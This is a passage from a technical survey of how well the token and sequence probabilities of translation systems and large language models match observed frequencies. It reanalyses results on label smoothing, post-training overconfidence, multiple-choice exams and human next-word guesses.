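| English–German Transformer | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 27.9 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

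(ECE is weighted ECE in percent. All BLEU scores use a beam of 10 and no correction for length.)

The two methods have almost the same ECE on the recurrent systems, but using one temperature nearly doubled the Transformer's ECE. The held-out data may partly explain this. Half of it was development sentences and half was sentences from the training data, and a model's errors on text it has already seen may differ from those on new text.

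The gains in BLEU are small. The paper describes gains of more than 0.3 on three systems, but the table has only one gain that large (0.4, for English–Vietnamese), followed by 0.3 and 0.2. The Transformer's gain of 0.2 disappears at its default beam size of four, where it scored 28.3 with and without the repair.

For wide beams, the paper compares the variable temperature only with the original systems, on development data that also supplied part of the calibration set. These are the losses in BLEU when the beam grew from 10 to 80 (or from 4 to 12 for the Transformer):

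| System | Original | Variable temperature |
|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| English–German, 4 layers | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| English–German, 8 layers | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| German–English, GNMT design | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| German–English, standard design | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| English–German Transformer | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The loss shrank in five of the six systems, which is fair evidence that miscalibration contributes to it. But part of the correction acts directly on EOS, and discouraging early stopping would help wide beams even if miscalibration did not contribute to the loss. A single temperature would have been a useful control.

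### Expected BLEU

Kumar and Sarawagi also wanted to test whole translations, whose probabilities are too small to check by counting. Their measure asks the model, in effect, to predict its own BLEU score. They take the system's translation ŷ, draw 100 other translations from the model at random, and score ŷ against each as if it were the human reference:

$$\text{expected BLEU}(\hat y)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=1}^{100}\mathrm{BLEU}(\hat y,\,y_m)$$

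If the model's distribution matched that of human translators, these samples would be as good as human references, and expected BLEU would equal actual BLEU on average. So they group translations by expected BLEU, compare each group's average with its actual BLEU, and average the gaps as ECE does. A group with an expected BLEU of 40 and an actual BLEU of 30 has a gap of 10.

For the recurrent systems, the average gap was between 2.5 and 7.3 before the repair and between 0.9 and 3.4 after it. English–Vietnamese improved most, from 7.3 to 0.9. The repair changed only token probabilities, so the smaller gaps are good evidence that better token calibration can improve the calibration of whole outputs.

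The measure failed on the Transformer, giving a gap of 98.8 both before and after the repair. Kumar and Sarawagi say that the model's samples were all nearly identical, so each translation scored almost 100 against them. That can't be the whole explanation, because even if every expected BLEU were 100, a gap of 98.8 would require an actual BLEU of about 1, and this system scored about 28. Also, a model that is underconfident about single tokens should produce varied samples. A fault in the sampling or scoring code seems more likely to me than a real property of Transformers.

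### What label smoothing does

The Transformer was the only one of the six trained with label smoothing. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the reference token towards 1. Label smoothing, at its usual strength of 0.1, pushes it towards 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, give the result for a perfectly trained model. If a token's true probability is q and the vocabulary has V tokens, the model will state

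$$\hat p=0.9\,q+\frac{0.1}{V}$$

A token that comes next 98% of the time would get only 0.88. In theory, then, smoothing makes a model underconfident about likely tokens.

In practice, label smoothing often improves calibration because models start out overconfident. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, trained English–German Transformers with and without label smoothing and tested them on true prefixes. Top-token ECE was 5.6% without smoothing and 1.9% with it. Applying a temperature of 1.13 to the unsmoothed model reduced its ECE to 1.8%. Smoothing seems to work by offsetting overconfidence with a bias toward underconfidence, and the slight underconfidence of the Transformer in the 2019 study is consistent with that bias being a little too strong.

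Better calibration explains only part of label smoothing's effect on translation quality. Müller and colleagues found that the unsmoothed model did not match the smoothed model's BLEU score at any temperature, even though it had the lower log loss at every temperature.

Smoothing has a cost for whole sentences. A factor of 0.9 matters little for one token, but over 20 tokens it comes to 0.12, so long translations lose much more probability than short ones. The extreme case is the empty translation, which consists of EOS alone. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, searched with a beam of 512 and got empty output for 52.5% of German sentences with smoothing and 43% without. They illustrate the difference with a 20-word translation, using average log probabilities (closer to zero is more likely):

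| | 20-word translation | Empty translation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 20 × −0.40 = −8.0 | −8.94 | 20 words |
| With smoothing | 20 × −0.51 = −10.2 | −9.41 | Empty |

The training data contained no empty translations, but the models still give them some probability. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the use of the same EOS token for sentences of every length, which lets some of its probability go to lengths that never occur. When they gave each length its own EOS token, empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, but they also exempted the new tokens from smoothing, which could have contributed to the drop. Another experiment, without any smoothing, also supports their explanation, since removing English–German training pairs with unusual lengths cut empty outputs from 42.5% to 1%.

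This error would barely affect ECE, because a log probability of −9.41 is a probability of about 0.00008 and EOS is almost never the top token at the start of a sentence. Peters and Martins (2021) likewise note in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* that a smoothed model can have a low top-token ECE and still assign too much probability to the empty string.

### Calibration on the model's own output

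All the calibration figures so far come from teacher forcing. In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) tested the calibration of Transformers on translations the models produced themselves. This requires a way to decide which tokens are right, because the output and the human reference can differ in length and word order. They used translation edit rate, which finds a small set of edits that turns the output into the reference. Tokens that the edits replace or delete count as wrong, and the rest count as right.

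For English–German, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.39 percentage points on reference text and 15.83 on the model's own output. The model was overconfident in its high-confidence predictions and underconfident in its low-confidence ones. It was especially prone to overconfidence on verbs, and more prone to both overconfidence and underconfidence on rare words and word fragments than on common, whole words.

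The two figures concern different events, so exposure bias may not explain the whole difference between them, though Wang and colleagues largely attribute it to that. On reference text, a token is correct if it comes next after the reference's own prefix, whereas on the model's output it is correct if it matches part of a reference that may have begun quite differently.

Even a perfect model would fail the second test. Suppose that 30% of translators render "usually" as "in der Regel", and the rest use many other wordings that share no words with it. A perfect model gives "in" a probability of 0.3, and then gives "der" and "Regel" probabilities close to 1, since hardly anything else could follow. If the model always picks this phrase, all three tokens match the reference in 30% of cases and none match in the rest, while their average confidence is 0.77. The model looks overconfident by 47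 points although every probability is correct. It is unknown how much of the 15.83 comes from this effect and how much from exposure bias.

The same doubt hangs over the training comparisons, which also cover dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training):

| Training | ECE on own output | BLEU, beam 10 | BLEU, beam 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25.49 | 23.03 | 22.90 |
| Smoothing only | 14.99 | 24.51 | 24.58 |
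| Dropout only | 20.75 | 27.52 | 26.93 |
| Both | 14.26 | 27.65 | 27.68 |
| Dropout with graduated smoothing | 5.07 | 27.76 | 28.07 |

Wang and colleagues propose graduated smoothing, which uses a strength of 0.3 where an earlier model's confidence was above 0.7, 0.1 where it was between 0.3 and 0.7, and none where it was below 0.3. The method gave the best BLEU score at both beam widths, but its low ECE is harder to interpret. To pass this test in the "in der Regel" example, a model would have to give "der" a probability of 0.3 after "in", which would be a very poor forecast of the next token.

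The table suggests that smoothing protects against wide beams, but Liang and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests on four language pairs, smoothed models lost more BLEU than unsmoothed ones when the beam grew from 4 to 200. For English–German, the loss was 2.8 with smoothing and 2.1 without. The results may disagree because Liang and colleagues deliberately searched without length normalization, the usual correction for the advantage of short outputs, so smoothing's penalty on long sentences had its full effect.

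### The model that was already calibrated

Kumar and Sarawagi mention one exception to their findings, an English–French model built on convolutions (filters that slide over neighbouring words). Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) had studied it in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*. Kumar and Sarawagi report that its token probabilities were well calibrated in initial measurements, but they give no figure and leave the reason to future work.

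Label smoothing can't be the reason, since Ott and colleagues describe training on plain log loss. The amount of training data is a more likely reason. The English–French model trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs and showed almost no overfitting. Its perplexity (a measure that rises with log loss) was 2.54 on training text and 2.56 on held-out text. The same team's English–German model trained on only 4.5 million pairs, and its perplexity rose from 5.14 on training text to 6.36 on held-out text. If overfitting causes overconfidence, the English–German convolutional model should be overconfident and the English–French one should not. Testing both would have been a simple check, but the 2019 paper reports only the English–French one. The architecture and the language pair also differ from those of the six miscalibrated systems, so the explanation remains a guess.

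Kumar and Sarawagi add that the 2018 paper by Ott and colleagues corroborates their measurement, but its token-level evidence is weaker than that suggests. The paper showed that words appear in the model's samples about as often as in human translations, except for very rare words. Even the frequency-only model described earlier would pass that test.

Miscalibration also can't explain every drop in quality with wider beams. The English–French model had good token calibration, yet its BLEU score on 500 test sentences fell from 41.6 with a beam of 5 to 33.5 with a beam of 200, a far larger loss than any in the 2019 study. Ott's team traced much of this loss to training examples whose translations were just copies of the source sentence.

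### Newer translation systems

Large language models now do much of the translating, and recent studies mostly test whether a token is an acceptable translation rather than whether it comes next in a reference. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) tested Aya23 and Llama3-70B, two open models from 2024, on translations from English into five languages. Human annotators had marked the errors in each translation. When token probability was treated as confidence that the token was correct, the average ECE was 15% for Aya23 and 10% for Llama3-70B.

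This time the models were underconfident. Reliability diagrams show this for Llama3-70B, and we can infer it for Aya23 from the share of tokens that were wrong, which was about 5% in Sarti and colleagues' data. Overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than that share, so most of the 15% ECE must come from underconfidence.

Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, explain why this happens. When a comma, "like" or "such as" would all have been correct, a speech translation model split its probability among them, so each got a low probability. To correct for this, they sort the token probabilities, find a sharp drop and add up everything above it. If the chosen token is in that leading group, its score is the group's total. For one English–German model, this raised the correlation between the model's scores and human quality ratings from 0.165 to 0.297. The new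 scores are better for ranking translations, but they aren't necessarily better calibrated.

The opposite findings of 2020 and 2026 are therefore compatible. Wang and colleagues counted a good synonym as an error if the reference used another word, which makes a model look overconfident. When human annotators accept synonyms, a model that divides its probability among them looks underconfident. The models also differ, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal, but Marashian and colleagues warn that labels from edit rates don't reliably agree with human ones.

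*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that production systems still typically use beams of 4 to 10, and that wider beams often make translations worse. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) addressed this problem in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* by training language models to give higher probabilities to translations with better automatic quality scores. Before this training, a beam of 5 did worse than sampling 10 translations and keeping the one with the best quality score. Afterwards, it matched the best of 100 samples. They call this calibration, but they trained for correlation between probability and quality. The result therefore shows that beam search benefits from a good ranking, but not whether it needs probabilities that match frequencies.

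## Next-token calibration in large language models

Base models are close to calibrated on ordinary text, at least for their top token, and post-training usually makes them less calibrated. Results also depend heavily on which token counts as correct: the next word of a web page, the letter of the right exam answer, the result of a fair draw from a bag of marbles, or the word most people would choose.

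### Running text

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested 45 public checkpoints (saved versions of models) on 96 web texts from an August 2026 crawl, used to limit overlap with the models' training data. Each checkpoint made about 90,000 next-token predictions, always from the true preceding text. The count was 92,160 for the Pythia and DataDecide families and slightly lower for Qwen and Delphi.

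The test asks how much a simple correction would improve log loss. If p is the probability of the top token, the correction replaces it with

$$g(p)=\sigma\Bigl(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 changes nothing, while an a below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. The correction then rescales the probabilities of all the other tokens by a common factor. For example, if it lowers the top token from 0.80 to 0.75, the other tokens share 0.25 instead of 0.20, so each one's probability grows by a quarter. The researchers fitted a and b on half of the texts, scored the correction on the other half, and then swapped the halves. If a model's top-token probabilities already match the frequencies, no choice of a and b can help on average.

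The correction achieved almost nothing:

| Family | Checkpoints | Parameters | Log loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 | 14 million to 12 billion | 0.0004% to 0.0440% |
| DataDecide | 11 | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 0.0001% to 0.0076% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 13 | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.0011% to 0.0216% |
| Delphi | 11 | 0.4 to 9.7 billion | −0.0029% to 0.0171% |

Larger models were better calibrated in some families but not in others. In Qwen2.5, the improvement from the correction shrank with size, from 0.022% at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.001% at 72 billion, and the correction made the largest Delphi model slightly worse. But in Pythia, the improvement grew from 0.0004% at 160 million parameters to 0.044% at 12 billion.

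These percentages make the errors look smaller than they are, because the increase in log loss grows with the square of the gap between probability and frequency. For the largest Pythia model, 0.044% is about 0.001 nats per token. Giving a probability of 0.50 to events that happen 52% of the time adds roughly that much loss.

Top-token ECE also shows that the errors are small. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues calculated it with 15 equal-width bins and found values of 0.4% to 1.6% for Pythia and 0.6% to 1.3% for Qwen. With this many predictions, a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.3% or 0.4% by chance, so the best models score almost as low as a perfectly calibrated one. By comparison, Müller and colleagues' translation model scored 5.6% without label smoothing.

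The two-parameter correction can't detect errors among the other tokens, because it doesn't change their relative probabilities. It would miss the swapped probabilities of A and B in the earlier three-token example. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore also fitted corrections that use the whole distribution, including one that adjusts each token separately and one that is a small neural network. These reduced log loss by up to 0.33%, for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, where the top-token correction had reduced it by only 0.01%. So in the smallest models, most of the detectable error lay outside the top token. For Qwen, even these corrections reduced log loss by less than 0.04%.

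Such savings give only a lower bound on miscalibration. A few hundred pages of text are too little to fit a correction for tens of thousands of tokens, and an earlier, less restrained neural network raised the loss of the same small Pythia model by about 22%. A correction was easier to fit for the researchers' own models, which predict one byte at a time and so have only 256 possible tokens. The neural correction saved between 7 and 9 thousandths of a bit per byte for the smallest of these models and less than 0.4 thousandths for the largest.

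None of these corrections uses the text itself, so errors that depend on the context can still cancel, as they do in the frequency-only model. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that real models rely on overall token frequencies when they have little other information. It measured how strongly the frequencies influenced each prediction. In Llama models, the influence fell as coherent text accumulated, stayed high for shuffled tokens, and jumped when the text switched to a different article halfway through. Relying on frequencies is a sensible way to stay calibrated when a model has little information, but the paper did not test calibration.

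### Exam questions with one-letter answers

All 45 checkpoints were base models, but most people use post-trained ones. Researchers usually compare the calibration of the two on multiple-choice exams, where the next token is the answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) helped establish the view that base models are well calibrated on these exams and that post-training makes their calibration worse.

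Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, checked this on newer models and asked whether the training or the chat format was responsible. They used MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and tested each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own chat template, the formatting that marks user and assistant turns.

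| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: post-trained, chat | ECE: base | ECE: post-trained, plain | ECE: post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

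(All figures are percentages.)

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. ECE rose by an average of 16 points, 13 from the training and 3 from the chat template. Within each family, the larger model had the lower ECE after post-training.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe pooling the probabilities of all four answer letters, but their numbers don't fit that method. They report a Brier score of 0.416 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, and a model that is right 58% of the time can't score above about 0.35 if the average runs over all four letters. The figures make sense if they cover only the letter the model chose. In that case, Gemma 3 4B must have put nearly all its probability on one letter for almost every question, while getting 58% of them right.

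The sample also seems to be small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the paper match a whole number of correct answers out of 285, which suggests a test of five questions per subject. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of four or five points by chance. The base models may therefore be much better calibrated than the table suggests. The effect of post-training is too large to be due to chance, except perhaps in Llama 3.1 70B, where it is smallest.

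The post-trained models were also less well calibrated on a different one-token test. Each model was given a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct, and the test measured the probability it assigned to the token "true". Average ECE was 10% for the base models and 29% for the post-trained models with the chat template.

They cite two studies from 2025 that suggest possible causes. Leng and colleagues found that the reward models used in post-training often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues argued that training on human preferences concentrates probability on the preferred answer, leaving less for alternatives that might be right.

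### The letter and the written answer

In a post-trained model, the option letter with the highest probability as the first token may not be the answer the model goes on to write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two in six models, using a trained classifier to identify the option the model chose in each full response.

On MMLU, the first-token letter differed from the written answer in 51% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 35% for the 13-billion version and 13% for the 70-billion version. Mixtral had the lowest rate, at 9%. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first-token letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) also reports that written answers generally score higher on MMLU. On opinion survey questions, the rate of mismatch reached 66%.

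This happens partly because a chat model may open with "Sure" or decline to answer. The wording of the prompt also matters. For Llama 2 70B, the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time when the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", compared with 32% when the prompt instead told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

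A calibration test on first-token letters can thus measure the probability of a choice the model never makes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduced this risk by starting the assistant's response with "Answer:", so that a letter is the natural next token. The models in the 2024 study are old, and the mismatch was smaller in larger models. Models that reason at length before answering raise a different problem. Their reasoning has usually determined the answer before they write the letter, so the letter can have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning is often wrong.

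### Choices with known odds

For some prompts, we know exactly what the probabilities should be. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses about 200,000 such prompts, written from templates. In most, someone draws a marble at random from a bag of, say, 17 red and 99 blue marbles, and the text stops just before the color. Others put the same kind of odds in a short story, such as lightning striking one tree in a grove of two species, or ask for a number drawn uniformly from a range. The researchers tested eight open models, in base and post-trained versions, and four OpenAI models. They told the post-trained models to match the numbers in the text.

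GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7% when the correct probability was 50.2%. Across all the marble problems, its probability for each color was off by about 28 percentage points on average. (The reported distance of 0.40 is this error multiplied by the square root of 2.) A rule that always gives the more numerous color 100% would be off by about 33 points, while one that always gives it 70% would be off by only about 11, a smaller error than any model's.

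The base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colors, because a sentence can continue in many other ways, and this makes their calibration hard to judge. Most post-trained models put far more probability on the two colors, but too much of it on one. Their entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, was on average less than half of what it should have been given the odds.

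The errors also followed patterns that had nothing to do with the odds:

- **Order and wording.** When the prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini favored purple in all 100 combinations of numbers. When white came first, it tended to choose the more numerous color.
- **Position.** Llama 3.1 8B often favored whichever option came second.
- **Number frequency.** Base models did worse when one of the two numbers was much more common in a large text corpus than the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.71 on the marble problems. For the OpenAI models the correlation ran the other way.

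On the short stories, no model beat the rule of always picking the more numerous option. But the OpenAI models often put only about half of their probability on the two valid words, and the distance measure counts the missing half as error, so their results on the stories depend partly on phrasing.

A base model could predict text perfectly and still fail this test, because writers may have their characters draw the rare marble more often than the odds imply. A good forecast of the next word would then give the rare color a higher probability than its share of the marbles. This explanation doesn't apply to post-trained models when the prompt instructs them to follow the odds. If they fail, they have failed to follow an instruction, which doesn't show that they would be miscalibrated on ordinary text.

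Newer models still have this problem. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random draws from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, the median pass rate was only 7%. With 1,000 draws, a statistical test can reject a model for fairly small deviations, so the pass rate doesn't measure how large the errors were. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes some of these errors. Gemini and Qwen3 models showed a good understanding of the distributions but favored particular numbers, such as 7 and 42, and changing the order of the options changed their choices.

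Which of these tests a researcher can run depends on access to token probabilities. Anyone can compute the full distribution of a model whose weights are public, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did so for models as recent as Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. For closed models, access depends on what the provider returns. Lovering and colleagues read probabilities from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Without access, a researcher has to sample repeatedly and count the outcomes. For an event with probability 0.5, the typical error of this estimate is about 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 samples and 8 after 40.

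### What people would say next

Real text gives only one continuation for each context, even where many others would fit. To collect more, researchers show many people the same opening words and ask each person for the next word.

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used a collection of 2,687 such openings with about 40 guesses each. For each opening they compared the distribution of people's guesses, p, with the distribution of words sampled from a model, q, using total variation distance:

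$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_w|p(w)-q(w)|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. The human guesses were also split into two groups, which were compared with each other.

| Compared with people's guesses | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.42 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |
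| ChatGPT, asked for a list of 40 words | 0.82 |

Much of the 0.42 is due to chance, since two groups of about twenty people will differ even if they think alike. The models still did clearly worse. Ilia and Aziz calculated that they would have to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones for it to do as well as people. GPT-2 did well where grammar left little choice and badly where many words were possible. ChatGPT, the only post-trained model, was furthest from the human guesses.

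Yet GPT-2's top-token ECE was only 2% when the word in the original text counted as the right answer. The two results are compatible because top-token ECE covers only the top word and pools contexts, so errors can cancel. The comparison with people covers all the words in each context separately, so it penalizes a model for missing information as well as for miscalibration.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that ECE is misleading if the tester counts only the most popular choice as correct. If 40% of people would write "happy" in some context, 35% "glad" and 25% "pleased", a model that states exactly these probabilities is as good as a model can be. But "happy" is always the majority choice, so the model's top word counts as right 100% of the time, and the model looks underconfident by 60 percentage points. To close that gap, it would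 have to put all its probability on "happy", which would make its probabilities worse. The same happens if a judge accepts all three words, as with the human-rated translations described earlier.

Baan and colleagues showed the problem on sentence pairs that 100 people had labeled as agreeing, contradicting or neither. A forecaster that predicted the exact share of people who chose each label had an ECE of 25%, while RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, had an ECE of 14%.

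ECE is a valid measure of a narrow property when the target is the word that actually came next, so Ilia and Aziz go too far in concluding that researchers should stop using it for language models. They point out that GPT-2 has a lower ECE than the human guesses, which had an ECE of 14% against the original text. But at least part of that 14% is an effect of the small sample, because the most common word among 40 guesses tends to have an inflated share. If twenty words each had a probability of 5%, the most common would still typically get about five of the 40 guesses, or 12%.

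Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, made a similar comparison using 3,085 sentence openings with at least 100 responses each. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people gave. They consider this a likely case of miscalibration, although Pythia models of this size are almost perfectly calibrated on running text.

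One reason for the conflict is that they sorted words by how many people gave them, whereas calibration requires sorting by the model's probability. Suppose 75% of people would give a word after one opening and 5% would give it after another, equally common opening. A model that can't tell the openings apart gives the word a probability of 40% both times, which is correct on average. Someone who looks only at the opening where the word is popular will compare 40% with 75% and call the model underconfident. The task also differs from ordinary text. The openings came from sentences missing their final word, such as one about a man who hated bees and was afraid of encountering a particular thing. People wrote "hive" or "swarm", but one of the smaller Pythia models also ranked "new" among its top five, which makes sense only if the sentence continues.

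### Recalibrating post-trained models

Changing the temperature is the easiest fix, but it can improve the ECE without bringing the model's distribution much closer to people's judgements. In Baan and colleagues' experiment, temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 14% to 3%, but its average distance from people's judgements fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. When Ilia and Aziz lowered GPT-2's temperature to 0.5, its ECE rose from 2% to 35%, yet its distance from people's guesses fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61.

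Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, retrained 12 post-trained models to draw random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. They used two methods. In one, the model trains on numbers sampled from the right distribution. In the other, it trains directly on the correct probability of each next token, which follows from the probabilities of the complete outputs:

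$$q(v\mid \text{prefix})=\frac{\text{total probability of outputs that begin with the prefix and then } v}{\text{total probability of outputs that begin with the prefix}}$$

Suppose a user asks a model for a whole number from 1 to 12, with all twelve equally likely, and each digit is a token. Four of the twelve outputs (1, 10, 11 and 12) begin with "1", so the first token should be "1" with probability 4/12 and each digit from 2 to 9 with probability 1/12. After "1", the tokens "0", "1", "2" and EOS should each have probability 1/4. A model that gave all nine possible first digits equal probability would produce the wrong distribution over the twelve numbers.

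Both methods reduced the error on types of distribution absent from the training data, typically by a factor of two to four. No single temperature for the original model could match this. Even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model beat both retrained versions only for Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest of the 12 models.

Some of the improvement carried over to requests such as naming a random city. Retraining raised the number of possible first tokens that held 90% of Qwen3 14B's probability from three or four to more than 500, and the share of distinct answers from 11% to 49%. These requests have no known correct distribution, so the added variety isn't evidence of calibration. Another test had a clear target: models were asked to write exam questions with the correct answer spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Most models improved,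 but Llama 3.2 3B got worse, and several models more often produced questions in an unusable format.

Retraining also substantially lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on very short outputs discouraged the models from reasoning at length. Under the method that trains on next-token probabilities, log loss on ordinary text stayed the same or fell in 11 of the 12 models. The study didn't test whether retraining makes models less overconfident about exam answers, so it doesn't show that this method reverses the loss of calibration in the MMLU table.

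Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried to reduce that overconfidence without retraining. They again asked models whether a proposed answer was true, but moved the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's. The average probability of "true" fell by 16 points and ECE by 10. The fall in ECE ranged from almost nothing for Qwen3 4B to 25 points for Gemma 3 4B. They conclude that models are overconfident in their own answers.

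The drop in expected calibration error (ECE) is less impressive than it looks, because the test included all four options of every question, and three of the four are always wrong. Lowering every probability improves calibration on such a set. In normal use, a model is asked about the answer it chose. These models choose correctly about 73% of the time on average, so the same reduction could make them underconfident in their chosen answers.

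## Testing probabilities over sets of outputs

A complete output is so improbable that it almost never appears twice, so testers can't check its probability by counting how often it occurs, the way they can with tokens. Reich and colleagues gave this reason for testing translation models only on tokens.

A tester can instead group outputs into sets that occur often enough to count. In the toy model that writes only "yes" and "ok", two outputs have "ok" as their second word, with probabilities 0.15 and 0.28. The model therefore gives "the second word is ok" a probability of 0.43. Such a sum, over all outputs that share a feature, is called a marginal probability. The tester can collect many forecasts near 0.43 and check whether about 43% of them come true.

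### Tags and links

In *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, Nguyen and O'Connor (2015) applied this idea to part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They compared two older designs, a hidden Markov model (HMM) and a conditional random field (CRF), which both assign a probability to every possible sequence of tags. For each word and tag, they added up the probabilities of all the sequences that give the word that tag. With 33,306 words and 47 tags, this gave almost 1.6 million forecasts to compare with human labels.

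Most of the forecasts were close to 0 or 1, so Nguyen and O'Connor used equal-count bins, with 5,000 forecasts in each. If an event happens in a fraction p of the β forecasts in a bin, the standard error of that fraction (its typical chance error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}}\le\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{\beta}}$$

With 5,000 forecasts per bin, it is never more than about 0.007.

The researchers gave the CRF less training data so that the two taggers would be equally accurate, at about 88.7%. The HMM was very underconfident, while the CRF was overconfident but better calibrated overall. The comparison also depended on the event tested. The CRF was better calibrated on 39 of the 47 tags, but the HMM was better calibrated on 29 of the 100 most common pairs of neighboring tags.

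Their third model linked phrases that refer to the same person or thing. It groups all the noun phrases in a document, and there are far too many possible groupings to add up their probabilities, so Nguyen and O'Connor drew 1,000 groupings at random from the model and counted how often two given phrases were in the same group. In one article from 1990, "Mr. Hussein" was grouped with "President Saddam Hussein of Iraq" in only half of the samples.

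The calibration error over 4.3 million pairs of phrases was below 1%, the lowest in the paper. This result is less impressive because most pairs of phrases in a document are unrelated, and a forecast near 0 is easy to get right. The model was slightly overconfident in its middle and high forecasts.

### Events of interest

Kuleshov and Liang (2015), in *Calibrated Structured Prediction*, turned such tests into a general framework. The user first chooses the events of interest for each input, where an event is any set of possible outputs. For a system that reads the handwritten word "land", the events might be that the whole word is right, that the first letter is right, and so on. A forecaster F then gives each event E a probability for the input x. It is calibrated if

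$$P\bigl(y\in E\mid F(x,E)=p\bigr)=p$$

where y is the true output and the average runs over all inputs and all their events of interest.

This average can hide errors. Kuleshov and Liang give the example of an output with two labels, where the first is 1 half the time and the second is always 1. A forecaster that gives each label a 0.75 probability of being 1 is wrong by 0.25 on both, but it is perfectly calibrated when the labels are pooled, because 75% of them are 1.

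The forecaster can be separate from the model. Kuleshov and Liang train a classifier on held-out data to predict whether an event happens, using a few features of the input and of the model's output. One of their tests used a handwriting recognizer that got 45% of words right. When they used its own probabilities to forecast whether the whole word was right, the average squared error was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.45. A forecaster that used only the length of the predicted word and whether it was in the dictionary had an error of 0.04.

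The dictionary was information that the reader didn't have. Good forecasts from a separate forecaster help people decide whether to trust an output, but they aren't evidence that the model's own probabilities were calibrated. The forecasts may also be inconsistent with one another, since the method doesn't stop the forecaster from giving a whole word a higher probability than one of its letters.

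### Forecasters for language tasks

Jagannatha and Yu (2020), in *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing*, applied the framework to models built on BERT, a neural network pretrained on text. Their forecaster was a set of decision trees. Its main inputs were the model's average probability over ten runs with dropout switched on, the spread of those runs, and the rank of the prediction among the model's two or three best. They compared it with a simple rescaling that fits a logistic curve to a single score:

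| Event | ECE: raw | ECE: rescaled | ECE: forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All part-of-speech tags in a sentence are right | 35.1 | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| A name in a news story is right | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| A medical term in a health record is right | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
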